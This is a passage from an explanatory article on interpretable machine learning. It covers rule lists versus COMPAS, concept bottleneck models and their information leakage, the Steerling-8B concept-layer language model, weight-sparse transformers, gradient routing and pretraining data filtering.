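2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
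4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is an imperfect test case because experts designed it by hand. The comparison shows that courts may not need a secret formula, but we can infer little from it about neural networks. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by using readable models to find errors in the data.

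Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. The obvious objection is that raw images and text lack such features. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a sparrow. Recognising one requires first identifying features such as beaks and wings, and neural networks are useful largely because they learn to do this.

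For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The comparisons are part of the computation, so the explanation they give is faithful. But it is incomplete, because the network also learns what counts as similar, and that part is still opaque.

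### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the intermediate features names. A first network takes a knee X-ray and estimates ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. A second, smaller network predicts the grade from those ten estimates alone. People have to label the concepts in the training X-rays, but not in new ones.

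There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** the second network learns from the true concept labels, and meets the first network's estimates only in use.
- **Sequential:** the first network finishes training, and the second then learns from its estimates.
- **Joint:** both learn together, with a loss that combines errors in the concepts and errors in the final answer.

Koh and colleagues compared these with an ordinary network on X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 concepts such as wing colour:

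| | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on X-rays, but it reduced performance on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. This largely answers the objection about images, at least for tasks where experts already agree on a list of concepts.

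A bottleneck also lets users ask what-if questions in their own vocabulary. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set the model's bone spur estimate to zero and read off the new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, the models became substantially more accurate than the ordinary network. Changing an estimate shows how the model responds, not what would happen to a patient if a surgeon removed the bone spur.

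### Leakage

All of this assumes that the estimate labelled "bone spur" carries information only about bone spurs. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that this assumption can fail. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". If the estimates carried no other information, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

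This happened because the first network's estimates are probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 3% chance that a 9 is a 4, because the shapes are similar, and a 0.1% chance that a 0 is a 4. Both estimates indicate that the digit isn't a 4, but the second network can learn that 3% usually means the digit is odd. Researchers call this leakage. It occurred even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

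*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c represents the concepts as yes-or-no values, ĉ represents their probabilities, and H is the uncertainty that remains. In the digit example, the yes-or-no values leave 1 bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 69% is possible only if the probabilities remove at least 0.11 bits of it.

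Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knows only those two true values can rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time. The model did so 99.9% of the time, so its values for the two named concepts must also have contained information about the third condition. Adding an unlabelled concept did not fix this, because the model did not reliably use it to represent the missing condition.

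Passing on only yes-or-no values reduces leakage, but many such values together can still carry information beyond the concepts they name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that confining the final step to the concepts can also make some models much less accurate.

Researchers can at least test for the problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer describe them. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's own design passed this test, while an earlier one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

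### Steerling-8B

Language is harder still, because no expert has a list of the concepts needed to continue any text. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, made one by having a language model tag 44 million short passages. This produced about 500 million tags, which the team merged into some 33,000 concepts covering both topics and styles. A smaller model then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages of training text. In a pilot study, people saw the words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

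The team used this library to train Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 1.35 trillion tokens. They wanted users to be able to trace any passage it writes to the input, to concepts and to training data.

The concepts come in near the end of the network. An ordinary transformer turns the text into a list of numbers h and computes a score for each possible token from h. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

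h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a fixed direction, which is multiplied by how active the concept is. There are about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and training determines what the unnamed ones stand for. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. Suppose the token "guilty" scores 4.0, with 1.8 from "criminal law", 0.2 from other named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "criminal law" at this last step lowers the score to exactly 2.2.

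To help attribute outputs to parts of the input, the team trained Steerling-8B as a diffusion language model, which learns to write by filling in tokens hidden behind a mask symbol. Because the mask stands for missing information during training, it is a natural baseline for measuring what an input token contributed. This removes the arbitrary choice of baseline from feature attribution, but the scores still come from integrated gradients and have that method's other limits.

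The link to training data is the weakest of the three. The system retrieves the training passages most similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues say that similarity is not causation. A developer could use the system to find car manuals that resemble a bad answer, but not to learn whether removing them would change the answer.

### How much of the model does this explain?

The team reports that concepts account for 89% of the model's output after instruction tuning, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 0.5 to a score, unnamed concepts 3.5 and the remainder 0.5, all concepts together would account for 89% of the score, but named concepts for only 11%.

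The exact arithmetic also applies only to the late part of the network. It shows how much "criminal law" added to the score of "guilty", but not why the transformer below activated "criminal law". Leakage is possible here too, and none of the team's four main measures of interpretability tests for it directly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers specific questions and does not make the whole network understandable.

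The base model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 27.9 to 55.4 for five other models. Its average was about 11% below that of the other models in the first comparison and 26% below in the second. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so these gaps do not measure how much interpretability reduces performance.

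The team also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute, which allows a fairer comparison. They conclude that the layer imposes a small performance penalty that stays constant with scale. This is encouraging, but the trend is hard to interpret because the same concept library makes up about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model and 4% in Steerling-8B. Training a version of Steerling-8B without the layer on the same text would settle the question.

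### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inside of the network readable instead of adding a readable layer on top. They limited each neuron to a few connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

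The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with the rest of the network held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

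The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers its type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the output. Deleting the few parts in such circuits badly damaged performance on the tests, but deleting everything else did not.

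A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. This is strong evidence that the explanation is faithful, because they had not already observed the failure. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

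Gao and colleagues studied three circuits chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later provided broader evidence, reporting that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The team does not expect them ever to match the best models, and has had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It has also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps that translate between the two. In preliminary results, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's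 answer.

Sparse training also differs from a concept bottleneck in that nobody chooses the concepts. The design makes the circuits small, but people still have to work out afterwards what each part does.

### Deciding where, or whether, something is learned

A developer may not need to read a whole model if she can decide in advance where it stores one kind of knowledge. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by changing the update rule:

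new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask depends on the training example. If it is 1 for one group of weights and 0 for the rest, only that group can learn from the example. In one test, the researchers trained a network to compress pictures of digits, sending what it learned about 0 to 4 into one half of its code and what it learned about 5 to 9 into the other. A decoder given only the second half could not reconstruct 0 to 4.

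Developers can also remove the knowledge by deleting the chosen weights after training. Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in a model of about 250 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after a method that suppresses knowledge once ordinary training is over. Their version of routing also coped better than filtering with wrongly labelled documents, probably because once the dedicated weights predict biology well, training on an unlabelled biology article changes the other weights little.

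Filtering is simpler, because developers only have to remove the documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. This was over ten times better than existing safeguards added after training. But the models could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection for a model that can search the web.

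Both methods give a developer a partial explanation before training begins. If a model trained on filtered text cannot answer a question, the filter probably removed the information it needed. If the model can answer, the developer knows only that the filter missed something or that the model inferred the answer from other text.

### Many accurate models

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one model, and another training run might have produced an equally accurate model that makes its predictions in a different way. Researchers call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

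Suppose that in some collection of X-rays, every knee has the same score for joint narrowing, N, as for bone spurs, S. Then three formulas for the grade fit the data equally well:

| Formula | Prediction when N = 1 and S = 1 | Prediction when N = 1 and S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 |
| 2N − S | 1 | 2 |

The three formulas give different predictions only for a kind of patient missing from the data. In the third formula, bone spurs count against arthritis. Any of the three could be the last step of a concept bottleneck, and its explanation would accurately describe how it made its predictions.

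Madsen and colleagues argue that their approach reduces the problem, because every training run must use the same named concepts, the same mask and the same way of adding up contributions. They accept that the weights will still differ. So two runs could give different reasons for the same word, and the unnamed concepts need not match. But the fixed vocabulary makes it possible to compare the runs. A doctor who sees the three formulas can reject the third, but she could not choose between three opaque networks on those grounds.

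Rudin conjectures that if a dataset allows many different accurate models, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. This fits tabular data, where very different algorithms often perform equally well. A readable language model may also exist among the accurate ones, but the amount of compute that sparse transformers need suggests that current methods cannot find it efficiently.

### How training fills the concepts in

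These designs explain parts of the trained model. A bottleneck shows which concepts an answer passed through, a sparse circuit shows the steps, and routing shows where some knowledge is stored. They don't explain how training gave a concept its content. Stein and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity can't be eliminated, and their reasons apply here too, because these neural networks still learn by gradient descent.

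About halfway through Steerling-8B's pretraining, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall, eventually dropping about a quarter below its peak. In the final third, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues noticed both problems during the run but looked for the causes only after it had finished, because they expected some of their difficulties to pass.

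They blamed the falling score on a schedule that hid more and more of the text, up to about 80%. A follow-up experiment supports this. Starting from the final pretraining checkpoint, where the model scored 0.298, they trained one copy with a varied share of hidden tokens and another with the share kept high. The first copy's score rose to 0.416, and the second's fell to 0.280.

The team's explanation for the overlapping concepts is less secure. They point to the same schedule and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept estimates instead of the correct labels, but these two changes happened together, and the evidence is mostly that the timing fits. The overlap shrank by 19% in the next phase of training, after the team had changed the schedule, the reliance on estimates, and the penalty for overlap. It then nearly doubled during instruction tuning, and the team says it is unclear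 why.
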